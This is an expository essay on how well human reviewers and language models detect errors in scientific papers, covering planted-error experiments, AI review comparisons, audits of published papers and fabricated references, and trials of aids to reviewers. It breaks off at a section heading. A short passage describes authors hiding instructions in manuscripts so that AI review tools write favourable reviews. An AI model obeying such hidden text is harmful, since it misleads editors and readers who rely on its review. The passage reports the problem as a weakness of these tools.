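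Greenhalgh also complained that the *BMJ*'s staff regarded peer review as a technical matter of spotting errors, whereas she saw it as scholarly interpretation and judgment. Reviewers can contribute a great deal that a count of errors doesn't measure. But to interpret a trial, a reviewer has to notice whether its results support its conclusions. In the migraine paper they didn't, and most reviewers missed this. To find out how much reviewers see, an experimenter could ask them to list every flaw they can find, or go back to those who recommended rejection and ask what else they had noticed.

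### Planted errors and natural ones

The detection rate in these experiments depends partly on the reviewers and partly on the person who wrote the errors:

| Experiment | Errors planted | Average number reported | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major | 3.4 | 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 1 | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 2 | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
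| Schroter and colleagues, paper 3 | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |
| Leopold's team, no difference | 5 subtle | 0.85 | 17% |
| Leopold's team, positive result | 5 subtle | 0.41 | 8% |

These experiments can't show whether orthopaedic reviewers are worse than the *BMJ*'s, because the planted errors differed. Leopold's team chose errors that a trained reviewer would need to read carefully to find, while the *BMJ* researchers planted errors large enough to make a paper unpublishable. The agreement between the first three experiments is encouraging, but it may be partly because medical editors have similar ideas about what a major error looks like.

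Planted errors could be easier to find than natural ones. The *BMJ* papers contained a far larger number of serious faults than reviewers would usually see in one manuscript, and a reader who has found two or three is likely to become suspicious of the rest. A planted error may also clash with the competent work around it. But a careless team tends to leave other signs of carelessness that can alert a reviewer, and these signs were less likely in the test papers, which had been good enough for a journal to publish. In at least one test without planted errors, readers did much worse. According to NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

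Reviewers who knew about the experiment could also have tried harder because someone was watching, or less hard because a poor review would not harm any patient or author. Some participants in the *BMJ* trial searched the literature and found the published originals. Schroter and colleagues report that some of these reviewers assumed the papers must therefore be good, while others realised that someone had corrupted them and looked harder. Leopold's team warned reviewers that a test manuscript might arrive during the year, but did not identify it when it came.

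Godlee and colleagues compared reviewers who did not know they were taking part in a study with reviewers who did know and received the same paper on the same terms. The two groups together found an average of 1.9 weaknesses, close to the averages of the other groups in the experiment, and none of the differences among groups was significant. This suggests that knowing about the study made little difference, at least for this paper.

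Volunteering probably matters more. About half of the reviewers the *BMJ* researchers considered did not take part. Those who left after the first paper had found fewer errors and recommended rejection less often than those who stayed. If the reviewers who never joined resemble those who left early, the published averages are somewhat too high for the journal's reviewers as a whole.

### False alarms

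The main results of these experiments are counts of the planted errors that reviewers found, without a false-alarm rate. False alarms are hard to count because reviewers write comments in their own words, and a criticism that matches no planted error may be mistaken, a matter of taste, or correct about a flaw in the original paper. To tell these apart, the experimenters would need a second reference standard covering the rest of the manuscript.

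Without a false-alarm rate, it is hard to say exactly what training achieved. The trained reviewers reported more of the planted errors and recommended rejection more often, which could mean that they had become better at telling good methods from bad, or only that they had become more willing to criticise. The same doubt applies to the reviewers who read Leopold's no-difference manuscript. They found twice as many real errors as the others, but they may also have made more unfounded complaints.

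Sending some reviewers the unaltered paper would do much to show whether reviewers are detecting the planted errors or repeating standard criticisms. Suppose 50% of reviewers report biased randomisation in the altered version. If only 5% report it in the unaltered version, reviewers are detecting the error. If 40% do, many of them are repeating a standard criticism that happens to be true of the altered version. Researchers gave language models a similar planted-error test in 2026. This control is even more useful for models, because a model can write fifty criticisms almost as easily as five.

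## Language models given the same planted-error tests

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California repeated the *BMJ* experiment with 15 language models. The weakest model found about half of the planted errors and the strongest found almost all, while the human reviewers had found roughly a quarter. In another test that month, which used a wider range of papers, the best of four models found about 60%.

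### The *BMJ* papers again

Rust's team posted its results on medRxiv, a website where medical researchers share papers before peer review. The models read the three altered papers that 607 people had reviewed for the *BMJ* trial. They found between 53% and 96% of the errors, according to *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, a report by the Polish technology site Geekweek. The best was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reached 99% on a second set of newer papers. Гоменюк (2026) gives 94% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 86% for its GPT-6 Luna in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a report for the Russian science magazine N + 1. The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

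Both outlets put the human detection rate at 27%, which is lower than any of the averages published in 2008 (29%, 30% and 33% of the major errors). At least two calculations give this number. One leaves out the reviewers who had received training. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before anyone was trained, and the untrained group then found 2.13 in the second and 2.71 in the third. That makes 7.42 of the 27 major errors, or 27%. The other counts all 14 errors in each paper, and gives 27% if reviewers found about one of the five minor errors. The choice hardly affects the comparison, since even the average for all reviewers is only 31% of the major errors.

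A model might do well on the old papers because it has already seen the published trials and the 2008 article about the planted errors. To check this, Rust's team put the same 14 types of error into randomised trials published in 2026. Opus 5.5 did slightly better on these than on the old papers, so it was probably not relying on memory of particular texts. Because both sets contained the same types of error, the comparison is a weaker check on whether a model has learned which types experimenters like to plant.

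Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews against a fixed list of the errors without knowing which model had written each review. Using Claude models to mark a test that a Claude model won is a weakness, but a fixed list leaves less room for favouritism than asking which review is better, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost as high under the same judges. A bigger concern is that the Claude judges may have accepted vaguer mentions of an error than the two people who scored the *BMJ* reviews did, in which case part of the gap between people and machines comes from the marking. Having the same judges mark the original human reviews would show whether this happened.

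As with the human reviewers, the detection rates should be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a model that raises every standard objection to every trial would score well on detection. Гоменюк suggests using the models like a spelling checker rather than as a full replacement for reviewers, partly because an error in an article does not always mean that the study is fundamentally flawed.

### One flaw in each of 200 papers

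Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four current models review 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 scientific and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Two of the models were proprietary and two were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. He then planted a single flaw, suited to the article's field, in the method or statistics of each article and tested the models again on the altered versions.

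Detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5% across the models. On the unaltered articles, 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. One model made one of these recommendations for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. A recommendation that is the same for every paper gives an editor no information, even if the accompanying comments are good.

Hamroun interprets the harsh verdicts as low specificity, meaning a high false-alarm rate. This is partly right, but it assumes that articles in leading journals are sound. Reviewers at those journals miss errors too, so some of the models' objections may have been correct. The verdicts also depend on how readily a model recommends major revision.

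### Why the scores differ so much

The choice of model alone makes a large difference to how many errors are found. The 15 models in Rust's experiment all read the same papers, and the best found almost twice as many errors as the worst. In Hamroun's experiment, the best found more than three times as many. A figure for the share of errors that "AI" finds in papers is therefore of little use without the name of the model.

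Scores also depend on the number of planted errors. A *BMJ* test paper has 14, so a long list of criticisms is likely to match several. Hamroun's papers each have one, so a model scores zero on a paper if its review discusses only other issues.

The type of error probably matters most. Randomised trials follow a standard design, and a model can learn from the great deal that doctors have written about how to appraise them. Biased allocation of patients looks much the same in a trial of record-keeping as in a trial of a drug. In a cell biology paper, a reader may need to know how a particular technique works to see the flaw. Schroter and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who reported biased randomisation far more often than errors about a study's context.

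Scores also depend on the instructions and tools a model receives. The clearest evidence comes from a Harvard experiment that had no planted errors.

### AI against well-paid reviewers

Critics of planted-error experiments can say that journal reviewers are unpaid, hurried and free to stop at the first fatal flaw. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used human reviewers who worked under much better conditions. They came from rapidPeer, a service at King and Worthington's university that pays outside experts to comment on researchers' drafts before journal submission. It asks them to read the entire paper, be comprehensive and write at least one and a half to two pages. Of the 74 researchers who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

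King and Worthington used all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each paper, one using the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, the other using a specially written prompt with access to web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews in pairs. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because order can influence a model's choice. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

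The AI review with web search won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner. GPT-5.5 also scored the reviews from 0 to 10. The AI averaged 8.7 and the experts 6.0, according to *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The experts did worst on figures and tables (2.95 against the AI's 7.57), which many of their reviews did not mention. On the use of earlier literature, the AI won every comparison with the special prompt and web search but only 62% without them.

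Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing which review was which, and chose the AI's in 26 of 30 judgments. According to 新智元, they agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another (80%). The 87% is almost no evidence that GPT-5.5 is a good judge, because a judge that always picked the AI review would also agree with the editors in 26 of 30 judgments. Kappa between the editors and such a judge would be 0.

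King and Worthington tested several other explanations for the result. The AI still won all 44 comparisons in which the two reviews were of similar length. After the human reviews were rewritten in the style of an AI, their average score fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. Claude's training data might have included the published versions of older papers, but without web search its reviews scored 8.2 on papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on those from 2025 and 2026.

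#### Incorrect claims

The criticisms in a preferred review can still be wrong, so King and Worthington split the reviews into separate claims about the paper and had a model check each one against the manuscript. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, for example if a reviewer complained that there were no robustness checks when section 5 described them. This audit used the AI reviews written without tools.

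| | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claim checks | 956 | 1,039 |
| Judged wrong | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one wrong claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

The researchers also tested the checker with planted errors. They made 258 sentences false by changing a few words and put them into the reviews. The checker caught all of them and wrongly flagged none of an equal number of true sentences. People then reviewed 90 of its ordinary verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the checker had wrongly faulted Claude. These results make it unlikely that checking errors explain the gap between humans and AI, although a deliberately reversed sentence is probably easier to catch than a natural misreading.

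The audit counted mistaken criticisms, which the older experiments did not. It gives the share of claims that were wrong, whereas a false-alarm rate gives the share of sound passages that a reviewer attacked. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript could refute it. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), claims that the checker couldn't verify stayed in the total but did not count as errors. An unreasonable demand for another experiment would therefore not count as an error.

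#### Criticism of the comparison

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) lists several objections to the method. Almost all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe a range that includes purely qualitative studies. A language model produced the criteria for comparing the reviews, and nobody measured how closely they matched criteria that people would have chosen. The editors also appear not to have been specialists in the papers' subjects. Erz still accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers, and uses them on his own drafts.

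These objections apply most to the editors' verdicts, because the editors had not read the manuscripts. They could tell which review was more thorough and better organised, but often not which was correct. GPT-5.5 also saw only the reviews in the main comparison. When it was later given the manuscripts too, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The objections apply less to the audit of claims, because its standard was the text of the manuscript rather than anyone's idea of a good review.

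King and Worthington disclosed that they helped to create and run rapidPeer, which is a conflict of interest. However, the result was unfavorable to the service, whose human reviewers did worse in the comparison.

Nobody knows how many errors the 124 papers contained, so the experiment can't give a detection rate for either side. This is its main limitation as evidence of how well experts catch errors. A review could win on thoroughness and still miss a fatal flaw. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, points out that the experiment also leaves open whether AI should help decide which papers to publish, since rapidPeer reviewers only advise authors on how to improve their drafts.

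Other 2026 comparisons of human and AI reviews disagree. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Differences between models and prompts may explain much of the disagreement, as they do for planted errors.

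Purely human reviews to compare with are also becoming hard to find. At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, 22.5% of survey respondents who had been assigned to review without AI admitted to using it, according to 新智元. The *BMJ* reviews are too old to have this problem.

### Reviewers that can be tricked

Some authors will try to deceive AI reviewers to get their papers accepted, for example by hiding instructions to write a favourable review where a model will read them but a person won't see them. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes AI review tools as easy to trick and their feedback as less varied than that of people. The experiments with planted errors do not test for such manipulation. The researchers hid errors in the papers but did not try to dissuade the reviewer from reporting them, so a model that finds 96% of the errors under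 these conditions might find far fewer in a paper written to manipulate it.

Journals also gain less from using several models when the models' feedback is less varied. Two similar models may miss the same errors, while two human reviewers often notice different things. King and Worthington note that the AAAI-26 conference has already added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. One AI review can add a different perspective to several human ones, but a second from a similar model would probably add less.

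### What machines tell us about the human misses

A model found 96% of the planted errors in the *BMJ* papers by reading the manuscripts, so the manuscripts contain enough information to find them, given some general knowledge of research methods. For these papers, this largely rules out the defence, often made of peer review, that reviewers cannot be expected to find errors without the raw data. The reviewers who missed the errors must have lacked time, attention or knowledge, or else noticed them and chose not to write them down.

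This inference holds only if the models detected the errors, rather than recognising the papers from their training or listing standard objections that happened to fit. The second set of trials makes recognition unlikely, at least for the best model, but the models may still have been listing standard objections, and nobody has published the false-alarm rates needed to check. Hamroun's best model missed 79 of his 200 flaws, but that doesn't show that nobody could have found them in the text.

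It is harder to say which human limitation matters most. The answer affects what would help, because training or a colleague from another field can make up for missing knowledge, but a reviewer who is short of time needs fewer papers to review. Lack of knowledge is probably part of the explanation, since training helped the *BMJ*'s reviewers a little, but even the trained reviewers missed most of the errors.

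The audit at Harvard is better evidence about attention. A reviewer who wrongly complains that a paper has no robustness checks already knows what they are and why they matter, and could have avoided the mistake by reading the section that reports them. Nearly two-thirds of the human reviews contained at least one claim that the manuscript contradicted, although the reviewers were paid, chosen for their expertise and asked to read everything. Some of these claims may have been badly worded complaints about checks that were present but inadequate. Even so, good pay and clear instructions evidently do not ensure that an expert takes in all of a long document.

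### Errors that models make themselves

A model that finds almost every error an experimenter has planted may still be poor at finding its own, because the planted errors can differ from the ones it makes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has learned the correct deadline for an appeal in 90 courts out of 100 and is confidently wrong about the other ten. If researchers plant wrong deadlines in answers about all 100 courts, the model can catch at least 90% of them. When it answers questions itself, however, all its mistakes will be about the ten courts it is wrong about, and it will catch none of them by checking its answers against what it has learned.

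Real models are less extreme than this. Some of their mistakes are slips that a second look can correct, and another company's model may get the ten deadlines right. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so a second model is less independent than it seems. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, for the same reason that agreement between two human raters is.

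King and Worthington's audit found natural errors in a model's reviews. Claude had the whole manuscript and worked at its highest reasoning setting, yet 37.1% of its reviews contained at least one claim that the checker judged wrong. The checker could find these mistakes because it had a document to compare each claim with. A rater who judges a model's answer to a difficult legal or medical question often has no such document, and would have to find one or already know the answer.

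## Errors found in papers after review

Experimenters who plant errors in papers have to guess which mistakes authors make. Researchers can study real mistakes by using a method other than peer review to find and count errors in papers that have already passed it. Reviewers missed or let pass almost all of the errors found this way.

These counts cannot give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers caught. If a journal's published papers contain 100 errors, review may have removed 90% of an original 1,000 or 9% of an original 110. Audits of published papers leave out errors caught before publication, such as one in a commentary by Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University. A chatbot that Topaz used to polish the text added a reference to a paper that does not exist. Topaz checked the references and missed it, but the journal's editor queried it, according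 to *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview with Topaz (林, 2026).

The counts also omit errors that the new method can't detect, and can keep growing for decades. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) cites a 1992 economics paper by Kocherlakota with an incorrect proof, which he and a co-author corrected in 2023.

### One trial report and 260 readers

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave 260 readers a published paper on stem cell treatment for heart failure. The paper contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot both be true. For example, it reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a certain lesion, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the total. It gave the change in one measurement as −29.3, although the measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539. It also reported follow-up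 tests on some patients after they had died or dropped out of the study. The paper had passed peer review, and after critics complained, the journal re-examined it, including its statistics, and let it stand.

The researchers asked the 260 readers to check the tables and figures for discrepancies, and a typical reader spent 20 minutes on the paper. Readers found an average of 1.8 of the 39 discrepancies (4.7%), but 161 readers (62%) found none. Only 30 found four or more, and the best found 26.

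Half of the readers were medical students, so this was not a fair test of experts. But the median reader among the rest also found no discrepancies, and readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5% of them. The scoring was also generous, because a reader who pointed out several discrepancies of one type in a table got credit for all of that type.

Many readers apparently didn't do what the researchers had asked. Only 30% later described looking for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables. Others said they had been comparing the treatment groups or looking for possible conclusions, which is how people normally read a trial. The 4.7% figure therefore doesn't separate readers who looked and saw nothing from those who never really looked.

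None of the 260 readers noticed that the paper implied a patient had a heart failure class of −24.8, on a scale that runs from 1 to 4. If all 39 discrepancies had been equally hard to find and the readers had worked independently, the chance of all of them missing any particular one would have been about 1 in 250,000. So the readers missed it for a common reason, and another hundred similar readers would probably not have helped much. Having many readers was still useful, because they found two discrepancies that the researchers had overlooked in their own long analysis.

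People who regularly look for contradictions seem to do better. For *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, also from Imperial College London, three scientists each read 100 trial reports, at a median of 23 minutes per report. Together with a senior colleague, they found 479 discrepancies. Of these, 62% were spotted by only one of the three scientists, and 14% by all three. On average, each scientist found 46% of the total. The true detection rate can't be higher than that, because the total excludes any discrepancies that all four people missed. The other study used a different report, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Times Higher Education reported that the paper itself was published with three mistakes, which a reader noticed almost at once.

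### Arithmetic that software can check

Some contradictions are regular enough for a program to find. Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, which can be calculated from the other two. A program called statcheck extracts all three from the text and recalculates the p-value. For example, a t-statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.07. If the paper reports 0.03, the error makes the result look statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold when it isn't.

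In a 2016 study, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck, a program that checks p-values against their reported test statistics, on papers published in eight major psychology journals from 1985 to 2013. Half of the papers that used significance tests contained at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic, and one in eight contained a mismatch that may have changed the statistical conclusion. A reviewer with a calculator could have found most of these mismatches, though many are probably slips in copying or rounding, and the program can wrongly flag a legitimately adjusted p-value.

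A similar check, called GRIM, works on averages. If 15 people answer a questionnaire that gives whole-number scores, their total must be a whole number. The average can be 8.47 (127 / 15) or 8.53 (128 / 15), but never 8.50. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) applies this test, and an extension of it to standard deviations, to three published trials of exercise for depression in heart failure patients. In the table of main results, seven of the nine pairs of averages and standard deviations were impossible.

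Their second audit concerned a small trial that had labelled its standard errors as standard deviations. With groups of about 16 people, a standard error is about a quarter of the standard deviation, so anyone who trusted the label would calculate an effect about four times as large as the real one. Jané and Mvududu found 24 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) that reported an effect for this trial, and 19 of them gave an inflated one. Two audits can't show how common such errors are, but the meta-analysts had to read the table closely enough to copy numbers from it, and most still used an implausible result.

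### False data in clinical trials

Software can check whether the numbers in a paper are consistent, but a careful fabricator can make them consistent. John Carlisle's *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020) examined 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, where he is an editor. For 153 of them, he also had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements. Because these were submissions rather than published papers, the study measures what a determined checker can find before publication, with and without the patient data.

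| | Trials | False data found |
|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) |
| Without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) |
| Submitted before March 2019 | 314 | 12 (4%) |
| Submitted after March 2019 | 212 | 61 (29%) |

"False" data here include copied figures and duplicated patients, but also impossible values and wrong calculations, so the term is broader than "fabricated". Carlisle judged 43 of the trials to be "zombies", so badly flawed that a journal would have had to retract them. His article gives the number of trials with false data as 73 in its summary and 74 in a later sentence, even though the journal arranged additional outside review because he works there.

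At first Carlisle asked for data only from authors he already distrusted, but those requests account for just 16 of the 153 spreadsheets, so they can't explain most of the gap between 44% and 2%. In 2019 the journal began to request data routinely from the countries that submitted the most trials. The share of trials with data rose from 5% to 65%, and the share in which he found false data rose about sevenfold. The countries were not a random sample, and Carlisle's own judgment was the standard for deciding which data were false. He knew where each trial came from, and he acknowledges that he may have been biased against some countries.

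One trial is more convincing than the totals, because Carlisle judged it first without the patient spreadsheet and then with it. He had edited the paper through five revisions before the journal published it in March 2019. That same month he obtained the 536-row spreadsheet, sorted the patients by age, height and weight, and saw that someone had copied whole blocks of data. The analysis took him more than 24 hours. He had the spreadsheet for another trial from the start, but did not notice its repeated sequences until the fourth revision. The authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data.

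Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) revisited 209 of these trials in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*. The journal had patient data for all 35 trials that deserved retraction. This is not independent confirmation, since they relied on the journal's original investigations. They also found that 84% of the manuscripts offered no access to the data, so it is understandable that reviewers miss invented patients.

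### AI audits of papers and preprints

AI models can check thousands of papers for errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,500 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences, and from the journal *TMLR*. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proofs and tables that contradict the text. A second instance removed false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

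The researchers checked all 316 of these flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They could see the AI's reasoning and were judging their own system, so they may have been a little too ready to agree. They also planted 90 errors in papers that team members had co-written, and the system found 60%. Taken at face value, the two rates imply about 6.5 real mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60), though natural mistakes may be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

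Most of the mistakes were minor, and a reviewer might have noticed a mistyped formula and ignored it. But the researchers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be substantive. In one ICLR paper from 2020, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. In another, from 2021, they found a simple counterexample to a theorem. Both proofs were in appendices, which reviewers may not have read.

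The average number of mistakes flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and it also rose when the researchers checked only the first ten pages. Reviewers may be catching fewer mistakes, since submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, but authors may equally be making more, and a count of surviving errors can't distinguish between these explanations.

A search for counterexamples gives some idea of how often unreviewed mathematical papers contain errors. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work without refereeing, and look for explicit cases in which the theorems fail. They tested 656 papers posted between January 2025 and July 2026. In about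 6% of them, the model found a major error, one that required reworking a central claim. In another 30%, it reported errors that were simple to fix. A counterexample is good evidence because a mathematician can check it directly, but this method misses every faulty proof of a true theorem.

Of 137 papers from August and September 2026, only two (1.5%) had major errors. Gehrunger thinks this is probably because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He adds that models may be worse at spotting errors in arguments that an AI wrote, in which case part of the improvement isn't real.

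An AI audit that finds no errors is weak evidence that a paper is correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years, passed twelve rounds of checks by three AI systems. A different AI checker then found an error that affected three places in the draft.

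### References and registry numbers that do not exist

Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, usually in less than a minute and without expertise in the subject. A nonexistent reference is therefore an indisputable error, much like one planted to test reviewers, but it occurs naturally. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta looked for such references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 (*Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, 2026).

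A program compared each of 97.1 million references that carried an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, with the record for that identifier. A language model removed harmless mismatches, such as shortened titles. The program then searched four databases for the remaining references and counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

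Three people checked a sample of 500 results and put the program's precision at 91%, so a few hundred of the 4,046 are probably false alarms. The researchers did not measure how many fabrications the program missed. The true number of fabrications is probably higher than their count, because they excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. The rise since 2023 fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the audit can't establish the cause.

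Fabricated references are still rare, at about one in 24,000 of those checked, so a reviewer who looked up every reference by hand would waste a lot of time. This reasonably excuses the reviewers of most of the 2,810 papers, but not those of the worst ones. 林 reports that Topaz's team found a paper in a cancer journal in 2025 in which 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. A reviewer who looked up three of those 30 at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

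Authors made similar mistakes before AI writing tools existed. Each clinical trial has a registry number that identifies a public record of its plan, so a reviewer can check whether the authors changed what they set out to measure. Benjamin Gregory Carlisle (2020), in *Non-existent ClinicalTrials.gov identifiers in abstracts indexed by PubMed*, extracted 38,001 of these numbers from the abstracts of published trials and found that 215 (0.6%) matched no registration. He examined 22 of the 215 and found that every trial had a real registration. In 17 cases the authors had got a single digit wrong, so these were typing errors rather than fraud. The journals included *The Lancet* and the *BMJ*.

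He infers that very probably no editor or reviewer of those 215 papers tried to open the registry entry. That seems right, but we can infer little from it about the other 37,786 numbers, because a reviewer who opens a correct link leaves no record of it. He also cites a survey of 203 reviewers that found editors never clearly asked for this check.

Difficulty can't explain why a dead registry number or a paper with 18 invented sources went unnoticed, though it could explain why readers missed the contradictions in the heart failure trial, or why conference reviewers missed an invalid step in an appendix. The more likely reason is that nobody thought the check was their job. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint. Cole and colleagues describe editors who count on readers to find discrepancies, while readers assume the editors already have.

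The planted-error experiments mostly tested whether reviewers notice faults in a study's design and analysis, which reviewers know they are supposed to judge. Errors found after review show that experts also miss simple factual errors, including ones they could check in a minute, when they do not expect to have to check them. An expert rater could approve an AI answer with an invented reference for the same reason, unless the instructions tell raters to look up references.

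## Trials of checklists, statistical reviewers and other aids to reviewers

Journals have tried to improve reviewing by training reviewers, sending them checklists and adding statisticians, and one conference had a language model comment on the reviews. Researchers have tested these aids in randomised trials but have rarely counted the errors reviewers found. The best results come from giving someone a narrow task, such as checking the statistics or answering a fixed list of questions.

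*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) found 22 randomised trials at medical journals and combined the results of those that were similar enough. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. An effect of 0.58 would lift an average manuscript above about 72% of those that went through ordinary review.

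| Aid | What the trials scored | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a statistical reviewer | Final manuscript | 0.58 (0.19 to 0.98) |
| Giving reviewers a checklist | Final manuscript | 0.19 (−0.22 to 0.61) |
| Revealing reviewers' names | Review | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| Hiding authors' names | Review | 0.12 (−0.12 to 0.36) |
| Training | Review | No clear effect |

None of these scores measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. The manuscript scale measures how clearly and completely a paper describes the research, so a paper on a badly designed study can gain points by describing the design better. Even for the *BMJ* training trial, which used planted errors, Bruce and colleagues used the general score for review quality. Of the ten training trials that Cochrane later examined, only the *BMJ* trial had a count of the errors reviewers found.

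Reviewers who knew that authors or other reviewers would learn their names wrote slightly better reviews but recommended rejection less often. They may have been fairer, or just reluctant to offend. Peer review also missed a contradiction in the meta-analysis itself. According to its summary, revealing names did not affect the time reviewers spent, but according to its discussion, revealing names increased that time.

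### Better reviews, without a count of errors

Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, asked 78 neurologists in training to review five manuscripts, each with ten planted errors, and gave half of them a mentor to discuss the reviews with. The planted errors offered a good way to measure detection, but the researchers instead used a knowledge test, questionnaires and a general score for review quality. The mentored group felt they understood research methods better (3.69 against 2.61 on a five-point scale). Test scores fell in both groups, and neither the test nor the review scores showed a clear benefit from mentoring.

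Training can also improve how reviewers use a scale. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) report an experiment with 75 public health professors in which a short training video increased agreement and brought scores closer to the correct points on the scale. The professors scored summary descriptions of grant proposals, so the result is not evidence that trained reviewers would notice more flaws in a full proposal.

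The largest trial took place at ICLR 2025, the machine-learning conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly assigned about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive automated feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, read it alongside the paper and commented on vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference organisers could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

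Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Those who revised after feedback added an average of 80 words. Across everyone assigned to feedback, including those who ignored it, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues also picked 100 revised reviews from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Two researchers compared these with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Because of how the reviews were picked, this figure does not describe the average effect. Authors' replies to reviewers were 6% longer in the feedback group. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one review assigned to feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

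Thakkar and colleagues did not measure error detection, and their system was unlikely to improve it much because they designed it to sharpen a reviewer's existing comments, not to suggest new ones. It would not have mentioned an invalid proof that the reviewer had overlooked. But it could have reduced false alarms. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model, the system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Such corrections were rare because the system had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it.

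A clearer review helps authors, who can respond to a specific criticism but not to a vague one. To find out whether reviewers also caught more errors, the researchers would have needed a list of the errors in the papers, perhaps from an audit like the one Bianchi and colleagues ran on ICLR papers.

### Adding a statistician

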